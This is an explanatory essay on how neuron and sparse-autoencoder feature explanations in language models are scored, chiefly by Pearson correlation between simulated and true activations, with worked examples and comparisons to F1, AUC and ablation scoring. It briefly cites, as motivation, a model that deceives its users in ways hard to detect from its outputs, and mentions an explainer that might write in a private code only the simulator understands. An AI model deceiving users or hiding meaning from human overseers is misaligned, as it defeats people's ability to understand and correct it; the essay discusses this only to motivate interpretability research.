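# Correlation as the default score for neuron explanations: the case for it and its limits

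## How a neuron explanation is turned into a score

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers and outputs one number, its activation. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron produces a new activation at each token. A neuron explanation is a short, plain-language description of the inputs that make a neuron active. The news site The Decoder quotes an example for a neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Researchers now produce millions of these explanations, too many to check by eye, so they need a score for how good each one is. The most common principled choice is the Pearson correlation between the activations that a reader of the explanation would predict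 and the neuron's actual activations.

People want these explanations because a model's outputs can fail to show how it produced them. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that relies on biased rules of thumb and a model that deceives its users, either of which might be hard to detect from the text it produces. Researchers can look inside the model instead, and neurons are an obvious place to start. For years they did this by hand, collecting the texts or images on which a neuron was most active and looking for what these had in common. This is feasible for a few hundred neurons, but not for a network with billions of parameters.

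There is a further difficulty, which is that many neurons are polysemantic: they are active in several unrelated contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trace this to superposition, meaning that a language model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so that several concepts have to share each neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. From the layer's activation vector *x* it computes a long list of numbers *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and then rebuilds the vector as

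x̂ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where *b* and the directions *d* are vectors that the SAE learns. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which drops the term *b*, training penalises both the distance between *x* and x̂ and the sum of the *f*'s, and the second penalty drives most of the *f*'s to zero on any given token. Each *f* is the activation of one SAE feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with one SAE that has about 131,000 features for a single layer; in all their SAEs fewer than 60 features were active at a time. The hope is that a feature, unlike a neuron, stands for one thing that a person can name.

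The difference between neurons and features hardly matters for scoring, because the procedure below uses only one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields such a number, whether a neuron, a direction in activation space or an SAE feature.

### Explain, simulate, compare

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI published in May 2023. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the procedure's three models. The subject model contains the neurons, the explainer writes the explanations, and the simulator tests them. In the original study, the subject was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the much larger GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

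Suppose GPT-2 XL has a neuron that activates strongly on units of distance when a number comes before them ("six miles") and weakly on the same words elsewhere. Suppose also that researchers do not yet know what it does.

They first run a large body of text through the subject model and keep the excerpts on which the neuron was most active. Accounts of the original study differ on the quantities. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, of which the explainer received the top five; Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 texts and the top 20. Both could be nearly right if the original study worked like that of Cunningham and colleagues, who adapted the method to SAE features, kept the top 20 of 50,000 fragments and passed five of those to GPT-4. The explainer receives each excerpt as a list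 of tokens with their activations, which Cunningham and colleagues rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For the invented neuron, the list would contain lines such as "six, 1" and "miles, 10". The explainer then proposes what the neuron responds to, which here might be "units of distance".

The simulator then receives that explanation together with new text, and no activations at all. It has to predict, for each token, how active a neuron with this explanation would be. The text has to be new because an explanation could otherwise score well by fitting the quirks of the excerpts that produced it. Here is one short test sentence, with every word treated as one token:

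| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| He | 0 | 0 |
| swam | 0 | 0 |
| two | 1 | 2 |
| miles | 9 | 9 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| walked | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| last | 0 | 0 |
| yards | 3 | 8 |
| home | 0 | 0 |

The simulator is right about "miles". It overshoots on "yards", since nothing in the explanation mentions that a number should come first.

The last step is to compare the two columns. Bills and colleagues mostly used the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the columns rise and fall together. For this table it is 0.90. A real test uses more text; Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on 640 tokens from ten fragments, half of them chosen because the feature was highly active there and half at random.

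In the simulation step, the original protocol uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, not only the answer it prints. A researcher can then take the expected level as the prediction. If the simulator gives 6 and 8 an equal chance, for example, the prediction is 7. OpenAI's public interface did not return these probabilities for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues had to simulate with versions of GPT-3.5. Scores in different papers therefore often come from different simulators.

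The models have changed since 2023, but the steps are much the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) uses Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the simulator must still give numbers from 0 to 10 based on a description alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a variant with a separate question for every token, as well as a simulator that uses OpenAI's original prompt with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For image models, *LINE* (2026) uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the simulator, and it predicts one activation per image from the explanation.

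Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of an SAE trained on an early layer of a small language model, with descriptions written by GPT-4. A feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one for the number 5, with some activity on personal names, scored 0.57. A feature for parts of personal names, mainly surnames, scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The vaguest description, about actions that a subject or object performs, scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activations tended to be slightly lower where the real ones were higher.

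### What the original study found

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons in each, and Bills and colleagues explained and scored all 307,200. Over 1,000 explanations, or about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI says a score that high means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. OpenAI also acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

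Average scores are low. Atkinson and Feucht report a mean of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 and the original prompt to explain ten random neurons from every layer and got a mean of 0.12, though their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's. Scores fell in later layers and fell steeply with larger subject models.

The low scores may be partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI notes that a neuron's behaviour can be too complex for a short description, or can track a concept for which people have no word. Bills and colleagues found evidence for this when they searched layer 10 for directions in activation space that were easy to explain. They adjusted each direction to raise its own score, and the resulting directions averaged 0.718. But the quality of the explanations also mattered, since GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. A low score alone is not enough to identify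 which cause is responsible. High scores were soon questioned too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports an audit of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained, and finds even those explanations far from faithful.

### Two lists of numbers

Once the simulator has finished, the network and the explanation drop out of the calculation. Only the two columns of the table are left. Write the true activations on *n* test inputs as a vector *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) and the predictions as a vector *c* = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). For the invented neuron,

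*a* = (0, 0, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0) and *c* = (0, 0, 2, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0).

*NeuronScope* (2026) also describes the correlation score as a comparison of two aligned sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 published ways of evaluating explanations, including some that look nothing like simulation, are all functions of *a* and *c*. The entries of *c* can come from a language model, from labels already in a dataset, or from the share of human raters who think the explanation fits an input. A common practice is to show people the images on which a neuron is most active and ask whether the explanation applies to them. This amounts to computing recall, a score defined below, using only the entries of *c* where *a* is high.

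Several rival scores need yes-or-no values instead of graded ones. Oikarinen and colleagues count a unit as active on some top fraction of the inputs, and an input as covered by the explanation if the prediction for that input reaches half of the scale. If the cut-off is the top tenth, the invented neuron is active only on "miles", while the explanation covers "miles" and "yards". Let TP (true positives) be the number of inputs that are both active and covered, FP (false positives) the number covered but not active, and FN (false negatives) the number active but not covered. Here TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 0.

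| Score | Definition | Invented neuron |
|---|---|---:|
| Recall | Share of the active inputs that the explanation covers: TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of the covered inputs on which the unit is active: TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Inputs both active and covered, as a share of those that are either: TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 |
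| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random active input has a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counted as half | 1.00 |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | Precision averaged over all levels of recall, as the cut-off on *c* moves from high to low | 1.00 |

F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). AUC and AUPRC keep the graded predictions and need a cut-off only for *a*. Both equal 1 here because the one active token also has the highest prediction. The choice of cut-off can change a score greatly. If the top fifth of the tokens counts as active, "yards" becomes a true positive and precision rises from 0.50 to 1.00, even though the neuron and the explanation are the same.

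Some of the original papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. The definitions above treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit. Some authors instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept in the explanation, so they call precision what is called recall here, and vice versa.

Detection and fuzzing, two scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced for SAE features, replace the token-by-token predictions with simpler questions. In detection, a language model receives an explanation and a handful of passages and picks out those it thinks activate the unit. If the explanation concerns positions in American football, a sentence about a tight end should get a yes and a sentence about the months in *The Lord of the Rings* a no. Fuzzing marks certain tokens in the passages, and the model judges whether they are the tokens that the explanation describes. A sentence about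 football coaches in which only the word "about" is marked should get a no, even though its topic is right. In both tasks, each entry of *a* and *c* corresponds to a passage rather than a token. The entry in *a* is 1 if the passage activates the unit (in fuzzing, if the marked tokens do) and 0 otherwise, and the entry in *c* is the model's answer.

Bills and colleagues also used ablation scoring as a check, though it takes more compute. It replaces the true activations *a* with the predictions *c* inside the subject model and measures how much the output changes, so it needs the network itself as well as the two lists.

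## The argument for correlation and its first premise

Bills and colleagues chose correlation mainly because it was practical to compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that the original study treated ablation scoring as the gold standard and found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for it. Oikarinen and colleagues later reviewed about twenty studies and found that each used one or two metrics, typically without justifying the choice.

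Anyone who wants an argument for correlation therefore has to piece it together from several papers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a unit's inputs is good to the extent that it lets a reader predict the unit's activation on all inputs.
2. The score should not depend on a cut-off for "active" or on the arbitrary scale of the unit's activations.
3. The score should fall both when the explanation is too broad and when it is too narrow.
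4. The score should be cheap to compute and should agree with costlier tests.

**Conclusion:** Correlation meets these conditions better than its rivals do, so researchers should use it unless they have a reason not to.

Premise 1 is a claim about what makes an explanation good, whereas premises 2 to 4 are requirements for a score. Someone who rejects premise 1 has little reason to care how well a score measures prediction. But accepting it does not settle which score to use. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also treats explanations as predictions about activations but scores them with F1.

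### Explanation as prediction

Oikarinen and colleagues think that a better understanding of the model is too vague a goal to measure, so they propose a narrower one. An explanation of a unit should be an approximation, which a person can understand, of the function *f* that gives the unit's activation *f*(*x*) on an input *x*. A reader should therefore be able to tell from the explanation which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

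A reader with a good explanation of the invented distance neuron would expect a high activation at "six miles", a low one at "miles away" and none at "home". On the prediction view, all three expectations count, even the uninteresting one about "home".

Most human studies have used an easier test, in which raters judge only the neuron's strongest inputs. The main advantage is that nobody has to label the rest of the dataset, but the rest then can't affect the score. If the strongest excerpts for the distance neuron all contain phrases like "six miles", the explanation "nouns" fits every excerpt and gets a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive on nearly all nouns.

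Weak activations are also lost, and they can follow a different pattern from the strong ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the most strongly activating images missed the dogs.

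One might reply that the strongest activations are the ones that matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50 by setting its neurons (strictly, its channels) to zero one at a time and measuring what happened on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image they computed an impact *I*(*x*), which averages the neuron's effect on the model's accuracy and on its loss, the quantity that training minimises. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and asked how much of the total impact came from the top fraction β:

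TI(β) = (sum of |*I*(*x*)| over the top β of images) / (sum of |*I*(*x*)| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would simply equal β. The averages over all neurons were as follows:

| Most active images included | Share of all images (β) | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

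The top 15 images matter between eight and nine times as much as average ones, but together they account for about a quarter of one percent of what the neuron does. MILAN, an earlier explanation method, uses the top 15 images.

This is good evidence against judging ordinary neurons by their top inputs. The exact shares deserve some caution, because the formula sums absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes in either direction can make a large total. The result also doesn't carry over directly to SAE features. A feature is exactly zero on most tokens, and replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so its whole effect comes from the few tokens on which it is active. Inputs on which a feature is silent matter for a different reason: an explanation that predicts activity on them misleads the reader.

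Another way to judge an explanation is to compare it with a correct one. The evaluation of MILAN asked crowd workers to describe neurons and then measured how close the method's descriptions came to theirs. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that a single correct description exists for many real neurons, because some are polysemantic and others respond to graphical patterns that have no name. The crowd workers had also seen only the images that activated each neuron most. Judging an explanation by its predictions doesn't require a correct description, because it compares the explanation with the neuron itself.

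### Objections to the prediction view

One objection is that the prediction view covers only half of what a neuron does. A neuron responds to inputs, but it also changes what the network does next, and the same response can have different effects. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "activates on periods" would predict its activations perfectly in both cases, but a reader would still not know which function the neuron has.

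Oikarinen and colleagues accept the point. They split the network at the unit's layer into two functions. The first maps the network's input to the unit's activation, and the second maps an activation *z*, with the rest of the layer held fixed, to the network's output. They call explanations of the second function output-based, consider them as important as input-based ones, and suggest that leaving them out may be the most significant limitation of their framework. An ideal explanation would cover both functions, possibly in two separate texts. They concentrate on inputs partly because most existing work does so and partly because the approach applies more widely, for example to a direction in activation space that has no direct effect on the output.

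This reply works, but it narrows the conclusion. Premise 1 is about explanations of a unit's inputs, so the argument can justify correlation as the default only for those. A researcher who wants to know what will happen if she switches a feature off can't learn that from a high correlation score.

Another worry is that people often want only the gist. Someone browsing thousands of features may prefer "legal terms" to an accurate paragraph of exceptions. People may also be unable to use a full explanation. Oikarinen and Weng cite Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), who found that people can often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations but quickly struggle with a larger part of the range. It may therefore be unfair to give a useful label a lower score because the neuron is messy.

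I think the answer depends on what the mark is for, and on the prediction view it is for accuracy. — 

Readers can take a low score as a reason not to rely on the label. For a messy neuron, they are right to do so even if nobody could write a better label of the same length.

The correlation lost by shortening an explanation can also be measured. Oikarinen and Weng explain a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as *w*₁ × dog + *w*₂ × pet, and add a concept only if it improves the predictions by more than a set tolerance. On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, their best version reached an average correlation of 0.377. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) limited the same method to one concept per neuron, which lowered the score by about a third, to 0.241. Whether a shorter explanation is worth that loss depends on the reader and can't be decided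 by a measure of prediction.

The hardest case for premise 1 is an explanation that predicts well and explains little. Imagine a table that lists every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, about 50,000 of them, with the neuron's average activation on each. Atkinson and Feucht note that the original study used a lookup table of this kind as a baseline. It is a formidable one. Let *m*(*t*) be the neuron's average activation on token *t*, and let *g*(*t*) be any other prediction that depends only on the current token. Over the text that supplied the averages,

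cov(*a*, *g*) = cov(*m*, *g*) ≤ sd(*m*) · sd(*g*),

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. Dividing both sides by sd(*a*) · sd(*g*) gives

corr(*a*, *g*) ≤ sd(*m*) / sd(*a*),

and the table itself reaches this limit. So no explanation that mentions only the current token, however insightful, can beat the table on that text. An explanation has to use context to do better, as "units of distance after a number" does.

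Nobody would call the table a good explanation. Defenders of the prediction view can point out that the definition asks for an approximation *that a person can understand*, and a person can't understand a table of 50,000 numbers. But correlation doesn't measure whether an explanation is understandable. A sentence and a table that lead to the same predictions get the same score, so researchers have to impose the requirement separately, for example by limiting the length of explanations.

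Short explanations can fail in the same way. An explainer might write in a private code that the simulator understands and people don't. Atkinson and Feucht report that the original study checked for this by confirming that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models as explainer and simulator, because two copies of one model may share the same misunderstanding. An accurate word can also score poorly if the simulator doesn't understand it. One of Oikarinen and Weng's explanation methods used "leporid", which covers rabbits, and they suspect that simulators struggle with such names.

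Premise 1 is therefore too strong, since a good explanation needs more than predictive power. A weaker version is enough for the argument: among human-readable explanations of similar length, the one that better predicts the unit's activations is better.

### Who adopted correlation, and in which form

Researchers measured the correlation between neurons and concepts before they used simulation. The survey by Oikarinen and colleagues lists a 2020 study by Koh and colleagues on concept bottleneck models, networks whose designers assign a concept to each neuron in one layer. That study used correlation as one of its measures for comparing the neurons with human-made labels.

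Bills and colleagues brought Pearson correlation to language models and got their more encouraging results with top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test set is the strongest inputs and half is random ones. SAE researchers soon adopted simulation, but not always with the same formula. According to the survey, two prominent studies of SAE features, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), used Spearman correlation with top-and-random sampling. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, so it treats a neuron whose activations are 0, 1 and 9 the same as one whose activations are 0, 8 and 9.

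This difference is easy to overlook. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, say only that Templeton and colleagues used an approach similar to the original study's. But Pearson and Spearman correlation can rank explanations differently, and Spearman did far worse in the survey's tests, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

Oikarinen and Weng applied simulation to vision models in 2024. Their simulator estimates the probability that each concept is present in an image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. They compute the Pearson correlation over the whole test split (10,000 images for ImageNet), without giving extra weight to the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Using the whole split is practical because the simulator processes each image only once and can then be used to test any number of explanations.

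The 2026 study replaced the simulator with people and measured the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activations and human judgements of whether the concept is present. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), describes this as the first crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations to use correlation. Labelling every image for a single explanation would have cost about $600, so the researchers estimated the correlation from a sample.

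This history of adoption adds little independent support to the argument for correlation, though it does not make the argument wrong. Only about a quarter of the studies in the survey used correlation in any form. The 2024 vision paper, the 2025 survey and the 2026 human study also share two authors, Oikarinen and Weng, whose explanation method learns to predict activations across the whole range and so stands to gain from a score that rewards this.

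## What Pearson correlation counts and what it ignores

Premise 2 rules out scores that depend on a cut-off for "active" or on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations. Pearson correlation meets both conditions. If ā is the average of the true activations and c̄ the average of the predictions, the formula is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − ā)(*c*ᵢ − c̄) / √[ Σ(*a*ᵢ − ā)² · Σ(*c*ᵢ − c̄)² ],

where each sum runs over all the test inputs. Each term in the numerator multiplies an input's deviation from the average activation by its deviation from the average prediction. The product is positive if both values are above average or both are below, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The denominator depends only on how much each list varies by itself, and dividing by it keeps *r* between −1 and 1.

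For the invented distance neuron, ā = 1.3 and c̄ = 1.9, and the numerator breaks down like this:

| Token | *a* − ā | *c* − c̄ | Product | Share of the numerator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| miles | 7.7 | 7.1 | 54.67 | 66% |
| yards | 1.7 | 6.1 | 10.37 | 13% |
| two | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0% |
| the seven silent tokens together | −1.3 each | −1.9 each | 17.29 | 21% |

The sums under the root are 74.1 and 112.9, so *r* = 82.3 / 91.5 = 0.90. "Miles" supplies two thirds of the numerator. "Yards", where the simulator predicted 8 instead of 3, also adds a positive amount, because both numbers are above their averages. The overshoot lowers the score only through the denominator, by making the predictions vary more. Correct zeros on silent tokens also contribute, but in a realistic test, with thousands of silent tokens, both averages are close to zero and this contribution almost disappears.

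### Scale and baseline

Multiplying every prediction *c*ᵢ by a positive number α and then adding a constant β leaves *r* unchanged. The average becomes αc̄ + β, so each deviation from it becomes α(*c*ᵢ − c̄) and β cancels. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α (in the denominator, √α² = α), so α cancels too. A negative α would flip the sign of *r*. The same holds for the true activations, because the formula treats the two lists alike.

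Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, which suits a simulator that answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* defines 0 as no activation and 10 as very strong activation, but doesn't define the numbers in between. An explanation such as "units of distance" doesn't specify activation values either. If the neuron's real activations peak at 2.4, the simulator can't infer that from the explanation, so it would be odd to mark the explanation down for it. OpenAI's procedure includes a calibration step that converts predictions to the neuron's own scale, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* points out that this step can't change the correlation as long as the fitted slope is positive.

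There is also a good reason to ignore an added constant. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a hidden neuron's average activation has no functional importance, because the next layer adds constants, called biases, that can offset it.

The proof requires one α and one β for the whole test set. If a simulator gives a 10 to the strongest word in every excerpt, however weakly the neuron responds there, it effectively uses a different scale for each excerpt, which can lower *r*. Averaging several correlations relaxes this requirement. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that process images and text together, computes one correlation over the image tokens and another over the text tokens for neurons that respond to both, then takes the mean. A simulator could get a perfect score on this test even if its predictions gave no sign that the neuron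 was ten times as active on images as on text.

Correlation also gives faint predictions full credit. A simulator that predicts 0.01 on the right tokens and 0 elsewhere gets the same *r* as one that predicts 10 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Such faint predictions can arise when researchers use the simulator's expected level instead of its printed answer. The simulator might print 0 for every token but give slightly more probability to higher levels on the right ones. Those differences carry real information, but a person who read the same explanation might have predicted no activation.

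### Variance explained, with and without rescaling

The square of *r* has a concrete meaning. Suppose a researcher may convert the predictions to the neuron's scale with any straight line *kc* + *b*, and picks the line that minimises the squared error Σ(*a*ᵢ − *kc*ᵢ − *b*)². The best choice is

*k* = *r* · sd(*a*) / sd(*c*) and *b* = ā − *k*c̄,

where sd is the standard deviation. Substituting these values leaves an average squared error of (1 − *r*²) · var(*a*), where var(*a*) is the variance of the activations. So *r*² is the share of the variance that the predictions account for after the most favourable linear rescaling.

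The square of a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance. A neuron with the average score for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, 0.147, has about 2% of its variance explained. To account for half the variance, an explanation needs a correlation of about 0.71. There is still a reason to report *r* instead of *r*², because squaring removes the sign. An explanation with *r* = −0.8 tends to predict high activations where the neuron's are low, yet it has the same *r*² as one with *r* = 0.8.

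Unscaled explained variance takes the predictions as they are:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² / Σ(*a*ᵢ − ā)².

If the true activations are (0, 0, 2, 4) and the predictions are (0, 0, 4, 8), every prediction is double the true value, so *r* = 1. But the squared errors add up to 20 and the squared deviations of the true activations from their average add up to 11, so *R*² = 1 − 20/11 ≈ −0.82. The negative value means predicting the average, 1.5, for every input would have been more accurate.

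The gap between the two scores has exactly two sources:

*R*² = *r*² − (sd(*c*)/sd(*a*) − *r*)² − ((c̄ − ā)/sd(*a*))².

The first subtracted term penalizes predictions that vary by the wrong amount, and the second penalizes predictions with the wrong average. In the example, these penalties are 1 and 0.82. For the distance neuron, *r*² is 0.81 and *R*² is 0.65.

Someone who only wants to know which of two labels fits a neuron better can usually ignore these penalties. They matter once the predictions have to stand in for the activations, as in ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula from the original study:

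ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated activations) / *D*(average activation).

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, averaged over tokens. It measures how far the model's output probabilities move when researchers replace the neuron's true activations with the values in brackets. Like *R*², this score is 1 for a perfect replacement and 0 for one that does no better than the average. Doubled activations can distort the output badly, so researchers need to calibrate the predictions before putting them into the model.

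The size of activations also matters to someone who sets an alarm for activations above a certain level. It matters less for the weighted explanations of Oikarinen and Weng, one of which begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Their method chooses the weights by minimising squared error, so the overall size of the weights is meaningful. Doubling all of them would leave the correlation unchanged, but changing the ratio of the "ski" weight to the "sled" weight would change it.

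### Yes-or-no predictions

Some explanations support only a yes or a no for each input, and detection and fuzzing ask for nothing more. If both lists contain only zeros and ones, then ā = (TP + FN)/*n*, c̄ = (TP + FP)/*n*, and the average of the products *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ is TP/*n*. With TN (true negatives) for the inputs that are neither active nor covered, the Pearson formula simplifies to

*r* = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

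Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and machine-learning researchers know it as the Matthews correlation coefficient.

It is easier to interpret in terms of precision and recall. Let *p* be the share of all inputs on which the unit is active and *q* the share that the explanation covers. Then TP/*n* equals recall × *p*, and it also equals precision × *q*. Multiplying these two expressions and taking the root gives TP/*n* = √(precision × recall) · √(*pq*), and so

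*r* = [√(precision × recall) − √(*pq*)] / √[(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

If the unit is rarely active and the explanation covers few inputs, *p* and *q* are close to zero, which leaves

*r* ≈ √(precision × recall).

When *p* = *q* = 0.01 and precision and recall are both 0.7, the exact value is 0.697, so the approximation is already good for a unit that is active on one input in a hundred.

Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues agree with the formula. They took an ideal unit that is active on one input in a thousand and removed a random half of the inputs that the correct explanation covers. Precision stays at 1 and recall falls to 0.5, so *r* should fall from 1 to √0.5, a drop of 0.293. They report a drop of 0.147 because they rescaled *r* from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which halves every difference. For a unit that is active on half of all inputs, their figures imply that *r* falls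 to 0.58, which matches the exact formula, while the approximation would give 0.71.

The approximation leaves out true negatives, so adding a million silent tokens to the test hardly changes *r* if the explanation doesn't cover them. Correlation and F1 both combine precision and recall, but *r* is close to their geometric mean, while F1 is their harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to the lower of the two. An explanation with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4 gets *r* ≈ 0.63 and F1 = 0.57. One with 0.6 for both gets 0.60 on either score. The first explanation therefore ranks higher by correlation but lower by F1. Which ranking is better depends on how much harm the missed inputs do.

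### How a weaker second meaning disappears

Correlation's most serious problem arises with real activations, which are graded. For example, a polysemantic unit might be active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, 60 about cats and 40 about water. The explanation is "cat", and the simulator predicts 1 on the cat tokens and 0 elsewhere.

Both averages are tiny, so the formula reduces to

*r* ≈ Σ*a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / √(Σ*a*ᵢ² · Σ*c*ᵢ²).

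If all 100 activations equal 1, this is 60 / √(100 × 60) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so missing the water tokens lowers the score a good deal. If the cat tokens instead have an activation of 3 and the water tokens 1, the score rises to 180 / √(580 × 60) ≈ 0.96, although the explanation still misses 40% of the tokens on which the unit is active.

This is because activations enter the denominator as squares. The cat tokens contribute 60 × 3² = 540 and the water tokens 40 × 1² = 40, so water accounts for only 7% of the total. If an explanation covers only one group of equally active tokens, *r* is roughly the square root of that group's share of the squared activation, which here is √(540/580).

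A fuller explanation can even score lower:

| Explanation | Prediction on cat tokens | Prediction on water tokens | *r* if all activations are equal | *r* if cat = 3, water = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "cat" | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| "water" | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| "cat or water" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| "cat, and more weakly water" | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the last column, "cat or water" covers every active token and no silent one, yet it scores below "cat". The flat prediction is too high on water relative to cats, which lowers the correlation more than leaving water out does. Mentioning water raises the score only if the simulator predicts less than 72% as much activation on water as on cats. Aiming for a high correlation therefore favors dropping a true second meaning unless the explanation can also convey how strongly the neuron responds to it.

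*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* contains a formula that puts a number on this ceiling, though its purpose there is to work out what a rule that always picks the middle token of an excerpt would score. Let κ be the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. For a rarely active unit, a yes-or-no prediction that is right on every token scores about

1 / √(1 + κ²).

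For the cat and water unit, κ² is about 0.2, which gives the 0.91 in the table. If the active values vary enough that κ = 1, a perfect yes-or-no explanation scores only 0.71.

Whether this emphasis on strong activations is a fault depends on how the unit will be used. The next layer multiplies each activation by fixed weights, so an activation of 3 makes three times the direct contribution of an activation of 1. Someone replacing the unit with its explanation therefore mainly needs accurate predictions of its activations on cats. But someone who takes any activity as a sign of cats will be wrong four times out of ten, which a score of 0.96 does not reveal. The ablation experiment on ResNet-50 also suggests that weak activations matter more to ordinary neurons than the squared weighting implies.

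The ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs has the same structure as the invented cat and water unit. No real neuron is as tidy, though, and single-concept explanations of ResNet-50 neurons score far below 0.96. Researchers who study polysemantic neurons also use correlation, for example in *NeuronScope*, a method for explaining such neurons in language models.

Using a cut-off doesn't avoid the problem. If any non-zero activation counts as active, "cat" gets an F1 of 0.75 and "cat or water" gets 1. If only activations above 2 count, the two scores swap. Correlation needs no cut-off, but squaring the activations still determines how much the weaker ones count, without anyone having chosen that weighting. A better remedy is to include activation strength in the explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* scores a kind of explanation that divides a neuron's activations into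 ranges and describes each range separately. If an input matches the description of a range, the predicted activation is the middle of that range. Such an explanation could include water at its true, lower level and score higher for it.

### Curves, extreme values and constants

Pearson correlation is unaffected by a change of scale only if the change is linear. Suppose the true activations are (0, 1, 10, 100) and the simulator predicts (0, 1, 2, 3). The predictions are in the right order, but *r* is only 0.82, because the true values rise ever more steeply while the predictions rise in equal steps. The argument for ignoring scale was that a simulator has no information about what a 5 means for a particular neuron. That argument applies equally to curved scales, which correlation doesn't ignore. A researcher could take logarithms of the activations first, but then the score would depend on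 another arbitrary choice.

A few extreme values can also determine the correlation. If a unit has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens and 50 on a single token, an explanation that covers only the single token scores about 0.98, while one that covers only the other 100 scores about 0.20.

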